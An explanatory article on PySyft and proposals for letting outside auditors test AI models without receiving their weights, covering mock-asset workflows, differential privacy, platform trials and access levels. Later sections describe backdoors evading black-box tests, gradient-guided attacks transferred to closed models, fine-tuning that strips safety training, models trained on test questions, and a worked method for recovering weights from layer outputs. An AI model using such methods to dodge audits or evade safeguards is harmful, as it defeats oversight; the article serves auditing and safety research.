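# PySyft and proposals for auditing AI models without sharing their weights

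## How an outsider can audit a model that stays with its owner

An external audit of an AI system is a structured evaluation by people outside the organisation that built it. Auditors may test whether a chatbot helps with dangerous requests, whether it treats some groups of users worse than others, or whether its developer's safety claims are accurate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter checks on the leading AI companies, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. PySyft, a free software library from the nonprofit OpenMined, aims to give auditors more access than that while the model stays with its owner.

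Developers most closely guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them as the strengths of the connections between a model's nodes. Whoever has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. A thief gets the whole product in one file and can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples to change its weights.

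Auditors have good reasons to want a model's activations and gradients as well as its replies. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. Gradients measure how much a small change in each weight would shift a chosen score of the output. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, requires at least the activations.

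The usual compromise is an application programming interface (API), through which the auditor's program sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The weights stay with the developer, but the auditor sees only outputs, and the developer receives the test questions. A model trained on those questions, deliberately or by accident, will score better than it should. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that previously either the evaluators handed over their prompts or the developer handed over its weights. An API can also expose information about the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite earlier work in which people used API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train imitations of it.

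An entry in the British government's collection of AI assurance techniques, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, describes the practical drawbacks of three ways to give an auditor access to a model. An auditor who obtains a copy needs the computers and engineers to run it, and the copy may come to differ from the version the public uses. Visiting the company's premises restricts who can do the audit, where and when. A company that builds an API for auditors decides in advance which audits are possible, and it can refuse to support others on the grounds that they would be too expensive to build.

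### Structured transparency

PySyft's approach comes from general work on privacy, which was concerned more with medical records and credit scores than with chatbots. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system enforces rules, set beforehand, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge.

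The paper breaks such a flow of information into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. The envelope gives input privacy because the postal service can carry the contents without reading them. Output privacy means that the person who opens the letter should not be able to work out more than the writer meant to tell, so the writer leaves sensitive things out. A signature shows where the letter came from (input verification), and an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it on the way (output verification). Flow governance settles who has the power to change the arrangement, which the paper illustrates with a safe whose combination lock only the recipient can open.

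Trask and colleagues attribute the trouble with ordinary sharing to what they call the copy problem. Once a recipient holds a piece of information, the sender has no technical means of limiting what happens to it, only the threat of legal or social sanctions afterwards. Model weights are close to a worst case of this problem. The remedy is to let the other party compute on the information without ever holding it.

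The framework covers how a system can enforce rules, but not whose rules it should enforce. The paper warns that an information flow can be ideal for the people who designed it and bad for everyone else. This is a concern in an audit because the company being audited also owns the server.

### OpenMined's design, step by step

OpenMined applied the framework to AI audits in June 2023, in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. OpenMined makes PySyft and is the main source on it, and Andrew Trask is the first author of both the framework paper and the audit design. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the same workflow, but OpenMined thanks that centre as an early funder in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of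 a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. These ties matter little for claims about what the software does, since the code is open and anyone can run it, but they matter more for claims about how well it serves auditors.

PySyft works much like an earlier system, the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, but researchers don't have to travel to use it. At the centers, a researcher with special clearance enters a secure building without any electronics, writes an analysis at a secure computer and leaves without the results. A staff member then reviews the project, runs the code and sends the researcher any results that pass.

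Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and an outside auditor wants to know whether the chatbot's activations give any warning when it is about to recommend an unsafe dose of a medicine. The auditor could not find this out through an ordinary API, because it returns only the reply.

The company first starts a PySyft server on its own machines, which OpenMined called a Domain server in 2023 and a Datasite in later versions. It loads two private assets onto the server, the model itself and a log of 20,000 questions that users have asked about medicines. It pairs each with a mock asset, a fabricated stand-in with the same interface. The mock log has the same columns as the real one but made-up entries. The mock model takes in text and returns replies and activations in the right format, but its weights are random and its replies are gibberish. The auditor can only open the mocks and read a description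 of the real assets. In OpenMined's *Part 3*, the chapter of the PySyft manual on proposing a study, a researcher tries to read the real data and finds she doesn't have permission.

Deciding how closely a mock should match the original is harder for a model than for a table. A mock with exactly the same layers as the original would reveal the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret.

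The auditor now writes the audit as a short Python program. It asks the model each logged question, checks the dose in the reply against a public table of safe maximums, and records the activations at one layer. It then trains a small classifier on part of the log to tell safe replies from unsafe ones by their activations alone, and tests it on the rest. The program returns the number of unsafe replies in the test part and the number of those that the classifier caught. On the mocks both numbers are meaningless, but the auditor learns that the code runs.

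A mock cannot show whether the code measures the right thing. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes this problem in a trial of the workflow on private training data hosted by the research group EleutherAI. The evaluator's keyword search for RSV, a respiratory virus, ran without trouble, but only about one in nine of the documents it returned was a true match. OpenMined concluded that evaluators need to measure how well a method performs before they run it on data they cannot see.

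Next the auditor submits the program with a note explaining its purpose. PySyft restricts the program to the assets that the auditor has named, and returns an error message if the auditor tries to run it before approval. The company's staff then read the code. For a related tool, OpenMined advises reviewers to check who sent the job, which dataset it asks for, whether any line would print or export raw rows, and whether it uses only trusted libraries. In the invented case, a sensible reviewer would approve the release of the two numbers. The reviewer would object if the program also returned the recorded activations or the finished classifier, since either would reveal details of the model's internals outside the company.

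When the company reads the auditor's code, it sees the whole method, and it would also see any secret test questions in the code. The basic workflow therefore protects the developer's secrets but not the auditor's, which resolves only half of the conflict that Isaac and colleagues describe. Beers and Toner reported that, as of early 2025, OpenMined was still developing ways to keep an auditor's code private.

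Some questions also require data from a third party. OpenMined argues that the point of an audit is to find out what happens to people, and companies often have no data on what their users do after they log off. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether users who received an unsafe dose later rang a poisons helpline. The helpline would supply its own mock records, read the code and hold a veto, just as the company does. Neither would want to send its records to the other, so the joint program would run in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The auditor would get a count of callers, without the company learning who rang or the helpline learning what anyone had typed into the chatbot.

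In the simpler case, the company reads the program, approves it, and runs it on the mocks and then on the real assets. Suppose the second part of the log held 5,000 questions, 310 of the replies were unsafe, and the classifier caught 240 of those. OpenMined's *Part 4*, the manual's chapter on reviewing requests, has the data owner look at the real result before approving its release, so the company learns the two resulting numbers before the auditor does. The auditor then downloads them without having seen any weights, activations or user questions.

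This order lets the company withhold the 310 if the figure is embarrassing. Beers and Toner note that owners could refuse any question in deployments up to that point, and want legislation to compel access for important research. The auditor also has to trust the number. In the 2023 tutorial, the owner runs the function and deposits the result for the auditor to fetch, but nothing in that procedure proves that the figure came from the real asset, or from any run at all. OpenMined acknowledges that its simplest set-up requires the auditor to trust that the assets are genuine. It sketches five set-ups, and the later ones add verification until faking an audit would be very difficult in the fifth.

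The tutorial covers only the first set-up, which handles only fixed records such as user logs and training data. Its example is much more modest than the invented case. The private asset is a log of text that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produced in response to prompts, and the auditor's code scores that text for toxicity without accessing the model. OpenMined left audits of the model itself to later instalments.

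The steps have changed little since, but the owner no longer needs to set up a dedicated server. OpenMined's newer client, described on PyPI's *Syft-client* page, sends the mock data, the code and the approved results through cloud storage that organisations already use, such as Google Drive.

### What the answer can give away

Remote execution keeps the private assets on the company's machines, and during code review a reviewer can reject a program that would copy them out. But a program that looks harmless can still produce an answer that reveals its inputs.

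OpenMined's *Structured Transparency*, a set of notes from a course on privacy, uses an average to show how two results can together reveal one person's data. A teacher learns that the mean age of 1,000 students is 27, then asks again without one of them and gets 26.98. The teacher can now work out the missing student's age, since 1,000 × 27 − 999 × 26.98 is about 47. (The notes print 20, apparently by mistake.) The auditor in the invented case could do the same with one request that counts the unsafe replies to the test questions and gets 310, and another that leaves out a single user's question and gets 309. The auditor would then know that this user received an unsafe dose, and therefore something about what the user asked, even though a reviewer who read either program alone would find nothing wrong with it.

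Preventing this requires another tool, differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to results to limit how much any one person's data can change the probability of a given answer. One person's data can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, a factor of about 1.1 when ε (epsilon) is 0.1. Each answer uses up some ε, so the data owner sets a total, the privacy budget, and refuses further queries when it runs out. PySyft enforced such budgets automatically in trials at two online platforms, according to the British government's entry. Privacy tools like this can also let an owner approve some requests without a manual review, according to OpenMined's *PySyft* product page.

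A larger privacy budget gives weaker protection. OpenMined's examples use budgets of 20 and even 100. At ε = 20, the factor e^ε is already about 485 million, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. Budgets also add up when researchers share results, so ten researchers with a budget of 20 each could together extract as much as one researcher with a budget of 200.

Differential privacy protects the users in the log better than it protects the model. It hides what any one record contributes to a result, but every answer depends on the same weights, so a long series of answers can still reveal information about the model even when noise masks each user. To protect the weights, the owner has to use cruder limits. PySyft can cap the number of times a piece of code may run, and staff can remove details from a result before releasing it. EleutherAI removed details this way in the training-data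 trial. The search flagged roughly 60 documents, and after inspecting the results, EleutherAI gave the evaluator a summary without the documents.

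## From 2022: structured access and the first trials with PySyft

OpenMined came to AI audits from work on privacy, while researchers in AI governance reached a similar design because they worried about misuse. These researchers were debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings a developer should publish and which it should withhold to prevent harm. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the central question should instead be what people may do with a model that the developer keeps.

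### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and with the right computer they can use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics.

Sharing only part of the information works well enough for plain facts, as when a hospital releases some details from a patient's record and withholds the rest. It works badly for a model, because people can use the same file for good or bad purposes. Releasing part of the file either leaves the model unusable or lets people use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found substitute code online could still run the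 full chatbot and get the offensive replies. Publication also has the copy problem that Trask and colleagues had described, because a developer can't take back what it has released.

Shevlane concludes that developers should let others use a model without giving them its weights. This arrangement, called structured access, requires two sets of controls.

Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting access. To keep a language model from diagnosing patients, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool.

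Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from bypassing those limits by retraining the model or training an imitation on its outputs. A developer may cap the number of queries to make imitation harder. Some protections work on a copy that runs on the user's own machine. One method adds extra weights that don't affect the model's performance unless someone alters them, which makes performance collapse. But Shevlane calls protecting local copies an uphill struggle and prefers to keep the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor how people use it, change the rules and cut off offenders.

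The main example in 2022 was the API for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. OpenAI approved users and sorted their planned uses into categories. It considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It wanted to prevent open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that it would accept one that answered only mathematics questions. A company building such a chatbot could put a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to name a presidential candidate. OpenAI could then read the prompts sent through its API and check that the chatbot was as narrow as the company had promised.

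Shevlane distinguishes structured access from structured transparency, which governs only what somebody can know about an AI system. Structured access also governs what they can do with it. If a spammer used GPT-3 through the API and learned nothing about its weights, the arrangement would protect OpenAI's secrets but fail as structured access. The two overlap because a developer who wants to stop people from rebuilding a model has to keep much of its design private.

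### Where the auditor's code comes in

Structured access is mainly a proposal for releasing AI products safely, and only a small part of the paper covers how outsiders could study a model. The paper raises the subject because anyone can look inside an open model but not a closed one. Shevlane asks how much of this access a developer could restore without revealing enough for someone to rebuild the model, and leaves open whether researchers could examine single neurons or only the activations of whole layers.

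The paper proposes two ways to do this. The developer could give approved researchers deeper access in return for a promise not to share anything that would help reproduce the model. Or a researcher could upload a tool that automates an interpretability analysis, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. The second arrangement is remote computation, which is broadly what PySyft does. The paper does not describe mock assets, code review or a privacy budget, and Shevlane had not tested the arrangement.

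In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Shevlane compares remote study of a model to privacy-preserving analysis of health datasets, in which researchers submit code and receive results. The post names OpenMined among those building the infrastructure. It also suggests that labs let outsiders study checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to see how its abilities develop. External audits are one of several proposals in the post that structured access could support. The example given is a new collaboration in which Twitter would let outside groups audit its models and datasets through OpenMined.

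In its 2023 audit design, OpenMined described its method as a version of structured access that the user can customise, since the auditor writes the code.

### The developer's veto

The developer can still refuse access. Shevlane acknowledges the criticism that structured access concentrates power in the hands of AI developers, who may have commercial reasons to make bad decisions and may not be accountable to anyone for them. OpenAI, for example, wrote the GPT-3 rules, and at the end of 2022 it released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

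Part of Shevlane's answer is that publishing models would spread power less widely than people assume. Someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others use it. The weak also do not always gain most from a technology that everyone can get. If handcuffs became widely available, for example, the police would benefit most, because the law allows them to make arrests. This is a fair reply to people who want developers to publish their weights, but it does not help an auditor whose request a company has refused.

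Shevlane's other replies are more useful to that auditor. Governments could require developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access for interpretability tests. A trusted, neutral third party could take over decisions that developers now make themselves, such as which uses of a model to permit. A shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access", could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. It would also spare small labs the cost of building their own interface. When apc linked to the post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a commenter asked whether someone could build a common open-source system for any lab to use.

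PySyft comes close to answering that reader's objection, but software alone is not enough. A developer still has to choose to put its model on a shared platform, and a neutral body can overrule a company only if the company has agreed to obey it or the law compels it to. PySyft does make it harder for a company to refuse an audit on the grounds that it would mean handing over its users' data or its weights. In its entry on PySyft, the British government goes further, stating that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That is too strong for software which, according to the same entry, was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Even if the claim were true, a company that fears what an audit would find could refuse one without giving a reason.

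The software would be more valuable alongside a law, because a regulator could order a company to run a vetted program without ordering it to give up the model. There are precedents for compulsory access, though they involve online platforms. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Beers and Toner cite an American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which social media companies would have to supply information for research projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

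### Twitter drops out

The collaboration that Shevlane found promising began with Twitter's study of how its algorithms amplified political content. Outsiders could not replicate the study because it relied on internal records of how people used the service, and Twitter could safely publish only aggregate figures. The first milestone in Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* was to let outsiders repeat the analysis on synthetic data, with the real data to follow. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* described the approach as still a thesis that needed realistic pilots before anyone could safely rely on it.

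In September 2022 the work became part of a larger project under the Christchurch Call. New Zealand and France had launched the Call after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The governments and technology companies that joined promised, among other things, to examine whether recommendation algorithms lead people towards violent extremism. *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Hearn, 2022) set out a plan by New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter. OpenMined would build the software, test it on synthetic data and then let trusted partners use it on real data, in about nine months and for about US$1.5 million. Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team would provide the proof of concept.

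About six weeks later Elon Musk bought Twitter and began mass layoffs. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members of that team who said they had lost their jobs, and Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)* listed the whole team among the cuts. When the first project ended in November 2023, the British government's entry named LinkedIn and Dailymotion, but not Twitter, as platforms where OpenMined had deployed PySyft. The people inside Twitter who wanted outside scrutiny had gone, and no law obliged their successors to continue. Nothing suggests that the software was at fault. A month before the layoffs, Evan Henshaw-Plath, who had worked on a forerunner of Twitter, had told RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that only regulation would change how such companies behave.

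### LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The two remaining platforms, Microsoft's LinkedIn and the French video service Dailymotion, gave auditors real data. Microsoft was already a sponsor. According to *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report by researchers who had pressed for such a pilot, governments often mediated the earlier discussions with companies. Diplomacy probably helped the auditors gain access as much as privacy technology did.

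*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes how four auditors, three in the United States and one in Britain, worked remotely on both platforms. At LinkedIn, the private data was a log, covering 18 industries, of 70 million events in which the site had ranked posts for a user's feed. The auditors asked whether viewing activity differed between industries and how the choice of recommendation algorithm affected who saw job advertisements. PySyft enforced LinkedIn's privacy budget on each request.

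They found that technology, finance and law were over-represented on LinkedIn by two to three times compared with their share of American employment, while manual work was under-represented. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic biases. The comparison can't support that, because people in those professions use LinkedIn more than manual workers do, and the same skew would appear if the site showed posts in random order.

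A better test compares two algorithms on the same site. The auditors did this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when recommendations are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. LinkedIn's AI ranker scored 0.31 and its traditional one 0.28, each plus or minus 0.02. Those ranges overlap, so the audit found no clear difference.

Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations. Each video had a "suggestiveness score", which combined signals of violence and sexual content. The auditors asked whether three recommendation algorithms treated suggestive videos differently, and found that they did. The main algorithm, with 77% of the traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two handled only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suspect a deliberate separation to protect advertisers or comply with regulations,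 though they can't determine the motive from the logs. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

The main algorithm also gave 75% of its recommendations to a tenth of the videos. Its Gini coefficient was 0.68, compared with 0.44 for one of the other algorithms. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* concludes that LinkedIn spreads content more evenly than Dailymotion. However, it describes LinkedIn's figure as a spread across users and Dailymotion's as a spread across videos, so the two may not be comparable.

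Accounts of the safeguards at Dailymotion conflict. According to the British government's entry, both platforms used an automatic privacy budget. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion instead chose manual approval of every query, yet they also call the Gini calculation differentially private.

In practice, the trouble came from the mock data. LinkedIn's mock log was smaller than the real one, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers. The real log had long tails and many outliers, so code that had worked on the mock log ran into problems on the real data. The auditors had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests. Differential privacy makes this harder because the noise has to be large enough to hide the most that any one person could add to a total, so analysts usually cap each person's contribution in advance. A cap that fits the mock log will cut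 off part of the heaviest users' contributions in the real one, and each new attempt uses up more of the privacy budget.

The trial used real logs from systems that served the public, which makes it the most realistic of the early trials. But the auditors never ran the recommenders. They could count what the algorithms had shown people, but could not test what they would show a new user. They also did not study terrorist content, the reason the Call existed. Their independence is open to question too. The technical report on the trial has four authors. Wagh and colleagues list all four as OpenMined staff in 2025 and describe the problems with the mock data in the first person. If the auditors were OpenMined staff, the trial tested the software well but gave weaker evidence about whether an outsider could use it to hold a company to account.

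### Searching a training dataset for biology

The trial with EleutherAI involved language models instead of social media. The question was whether a model's private training data contained dangerous biological knowledge. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted the data, OpenMined supplied PySyft, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided advice and some of the data.

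The participants called it a demonstration and built the dataset for that purpose. It held more than 200,000 documents from two public collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca, and from a private set that the institute had filled with sensitive material on the organisms in question. These were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, all fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous organisms. The answer to the question was therefore yes before anyone ran any code. The participants wanted to find out whether an evaluator could get that answer without reading the documents.

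The evaluator used a standard keyword method called TF-IDF, which ranks a document highly if it often uses a search term that is rare in the rest of the collection. The method worked well for "subtilis", a word with few variants. 79% of the documents it returned were true matches, and it found 79% of all true matches. For "influenza", the figures were 21% and 57%. The search for "RSV" returned many false matches and found 60% of the true ones. EleutherAI considers the misses especially important, since a large model can learn from even a few loosely related documents. Many but not all of the missed documents were about commercial products and laboratory reagents.

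The participants could calculate these percentages only because they already knew which documents were dangerous. In a real audit, the evaluator would have no such list and might conclude that the data was safe after a search that missed two in five dangerous documents. EleutherAI, which released only a summary, suggests that a developer could let the evaluator read small samples, which would improve the audit but give up some secrecy.

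The evaluator also had to trust that the code had run as written and on the promised data, as in OpenMined's simplest set-up. EleutherAI and OpenMined both left verification for future work.

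## From 2023: how much access an audit needs

In the early PySyft trials, auditors analysed stored records and never ran a private model. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the research question. An auditor can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice by asking it a few thousand questions, but may have to examine the model's internals to find out why it does so. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked which kinds of safety research need which kinds of access, so that developers could grant the minimum each project requires.

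### What researchers used and what they lacked

Bucknall and Trager divide access to a language model into five categories:

- Sampling means sending prompts and getting replies, sometimes with the probability that the model gave to each possible next word.
- Fine-tuning may use the researcher's own examples or aim at a goal that the researcher sets.
- Inspecting means reading the weights, activations or gradients.
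- Modifying means changing the internals, for instance by setting some activations to zero to see what the model can no longer do.
- "Meta" access covers the training data, snapshots from different stages of training, related models of different sizes, and facts about the model's design.

Researchers can sometimes inspect or modify a model without seeing its internal values, and remote execution depends on this. For example, they can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, without viewing the activations. They can also set an activation to zero without knowing its previous value.

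Bucknall and Trager coded 66 safety papers to find out what kinds of model access researchers used in practice. They started with work published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and added papers that cited it. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which tries to make models more honest, helpful and harmless, relied on an API. Eleven used the researchers' own in-house models and eight used open ones. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Of the 15 papers on evaluating models, five relied on an API alone and three more combined several kinds of access.

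These counts show the access researchers had, which may differ from the access they needed. Private firms produced 37 of the 66 papers, and their staff could usually inspect the internals of their own models. Academics who wanted to inspect the internals of a closed model would have had to drop the project, so it would be missing from the counts.

The 12 interviews help to fill that gap. Seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, told Bucknall and Trager that access often determined which projects they took on. Open models were a poor substitute at the time. GPT-4 could easily keep track of which words "x" and "y" stood for, while large open models struggled, and one interviewee wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task. Missing information about models also led to mistakes. One writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training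 on human ratings, then learned after publishing that the model had never been trained that way.

In 2023, basic sampling was enough for many evaluations, though some researchers also wanted to fine-tune the model. Interpretability work required almost full access. But the interviewees agreed that interpretability was at an early stage, and one was fairly confident that no existing approach could support firm claims about safety. A developer could therefore reasonably have asked what an auditor would do with the activations.

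The interviewees disagreed on whether researchers could study a model's internals without learning what those internals contain. One tentatively thought they could. In causal tracing, a researcher alters activations at different points to map where the model handles a piece of information. The map need not show any activations or weights. Another interviewee objected that any such tool would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components. They may both be right, since a map can hide every weight and still reveal the architecture. A realistic mock model would also reveal it.

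### The research API

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" with more functions than the commercial kind. It would give researchers:

- more information about the model and its training
- the probabilities behind each word, and a choice of methods for picking the next one
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat a study
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

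Only the most trusted researchers would get the sensitive parts.

Bucknall and Trager leave inspecting and modifying internals off the list because the methods are immature and the information is sensitive. They warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the weights, at least approximately, without much difficulty. Their API would therefore not support the invented audit of medicine doses, which needs activations.

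Bucknall and Trager suggest ways to give deeper access without spreading dangerous capabilities. A developer could give more access to researchers it trusts, with a board independent of its own research deciding case by case. A neutral organisation could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers. Developers could also use technical tools that limit what a researcher sees. Bucknall and Trager describe such tools as still under development, and cite OpenMined's mock-based audit design in one sentence.

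### The case against relying on replies

Casper, Ezell and 19 colleagues, including Bucknall, argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should have much more access. They distinguished four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as word probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, training data and internal test results.

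They object to black-box testing mainly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The replies can also mislead. A developer may have trained the model on the test questions, and when an auditor asks a model to explain an answer, the explanation tends not to match how the model reached it.

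White-box access also lets auditors use gradients and fine-tuning. Gradients show which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful reply, so a program can search for dangerous prompts much more efficiently. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 by using the gradients of open models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training, so an auditor can use it to find out which abilities the developer has suppressed.

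Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show why auditors benefit from access to a model's internals. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. A black-box auditor can compare many pairs of replies and find no difference, but an untested pair might still show one. A white-box auditor can train a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two groups of users. If no classifier can distinguish them, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, in which case it can't tailor its answers to them.

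This test is better at ruling out unequal treatment than at proving it. A classifier that succeeds shows only that the model contains the information, since a model can detect a user's politics and still answer everyone alike. A classifier that fails may be too weak to find the information, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect. A good audit would use both tests.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. For example, if an auditor learns that a developer relied on an unrepresentative group of people to rate a model's replies, they know to check the model for that group's biases. The EleutherAI trial, in which the evaluator searched training data without reading it, was an attempt to provide some of this access remotely.

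White-box access almost by definition allows a more thorough audit, because a white-box auditor can also run every black-box test. It is harder to say how many more problems the auditor would find. Casper and colleagues review other people's research, and don't compare black-box and white-box audits of the same commercial system. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Three members of the team worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and would benefit from deeper access.

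### White-box methods without the weights

Casper and colleagues also propose a compromise they call de facto white-box access. The auditor can run any white-box analysis indirectly but can't copy the weights. OpenAI already offered a small part of this with GPT-3.5, which customers could fine-tune through an API without receiving the model.

A "flexible query API" would go further, with auditors developing their own tests on mock versions of the model and its data. The source Casper and colleagues cite is OpenMined's 2023 post on auditing someone else's model, so this is the PySyft workflow under another name. Their comparison of techniques shows how much it could allow in principle:

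| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box (word probabilities) | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by word probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interpreting weights and activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
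| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

On this view, the goal is an interface that lets an auditor do anything with the model except take it away. Nobody had built one. Casper and colleagues call the design of an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough for rigorous audits "an open area of research".

They also describe safeguards that don't depend on remote execution. Auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices with unrestricted white-box access, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. This takes more travel and staff time but is more flexible. Interpretability researchers often look at one result before deciding what to try next, which is slow if the company's staff have to read and approve a new program each time.

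Legal safeguards would cover what auditors remember. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality clauses and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. But contracts only punish a leak after it has happened, whereas a remote system can prevent some leaks if reviewers recognise dangerous requests.

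### How harmless-looking numbers can reveal the weights

A program that reveals the weights is difficult to recognise, because it can do so without printing them. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from the results of multiplying them by activations.

For example, suppose one layer of a model takes in two numbers, x and y, and returns 2x − y and 3y. Its weights form a grid, W, with 2 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row. The auditor doesn't know W but can see the layer's inputs and outputs.

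The input (1, 0) returns (2, 0), the first column of W. The input (1, 1) returns (1, 3), the sum of the two columns. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives the second column, (−1, 3), so two answers are enough to work out all four weights.

The same method works on a larger layer, though one with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 sufficiently different answers. A language model repeats the multiplication for every word or part of a word it reads, so a program that recorded the layer's inputs and outputs could collect enough answers from one long document.

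Now suppose the program returns only a summary score, the sum of the layer's two outputs. The same inputs give scores of 2 and 4. Many different layers would produce those scores, including one whose four weights are all 1, so the auditor can't tell which is the real one. But an auditor who could choose a different score each time could work out W from only four, so a cap on the number of runs matters too. A few approved scores could reveal only a tiny part of a model with billions of weights.

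A rule against releasing weights is therefore a poor guide for reviewers. It would allow the release of the recorded inputs and outputs but block the release of a small subset of weights, which Casper and colleagues consider unlikely to be a serious risk. Reviewers have to judge each request by what someone could calculate from the answer.

Developers and auditors will sometimes disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can object to a request and have the dispute adjudicated, though they don't specify by whom. In the basic PySyft workflow, the model's owner decides alone. An outside adjudicator would need enough technical knowledge to check the developer's claim that a request is dangerous, since a company could make that claim about any request that might embarrass it.

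### Access levels in 2026

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a standard that the code mentions.

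Access Level 1, which they equate with "best practice", is black-box access with basic information. It still gives evaluators much more than a public chatbot. They can test versions of the model without safety training, read its written-out reasoning and switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs. Level 2, "the state of the art", adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and more detail on the developer's own tests. Level 3, for "more innovative" approaches, adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports.

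The levels also cover how long auditors have access, because deep access is of little use to an auditor with only a few days to work. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Level 3 would allow longer. But Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

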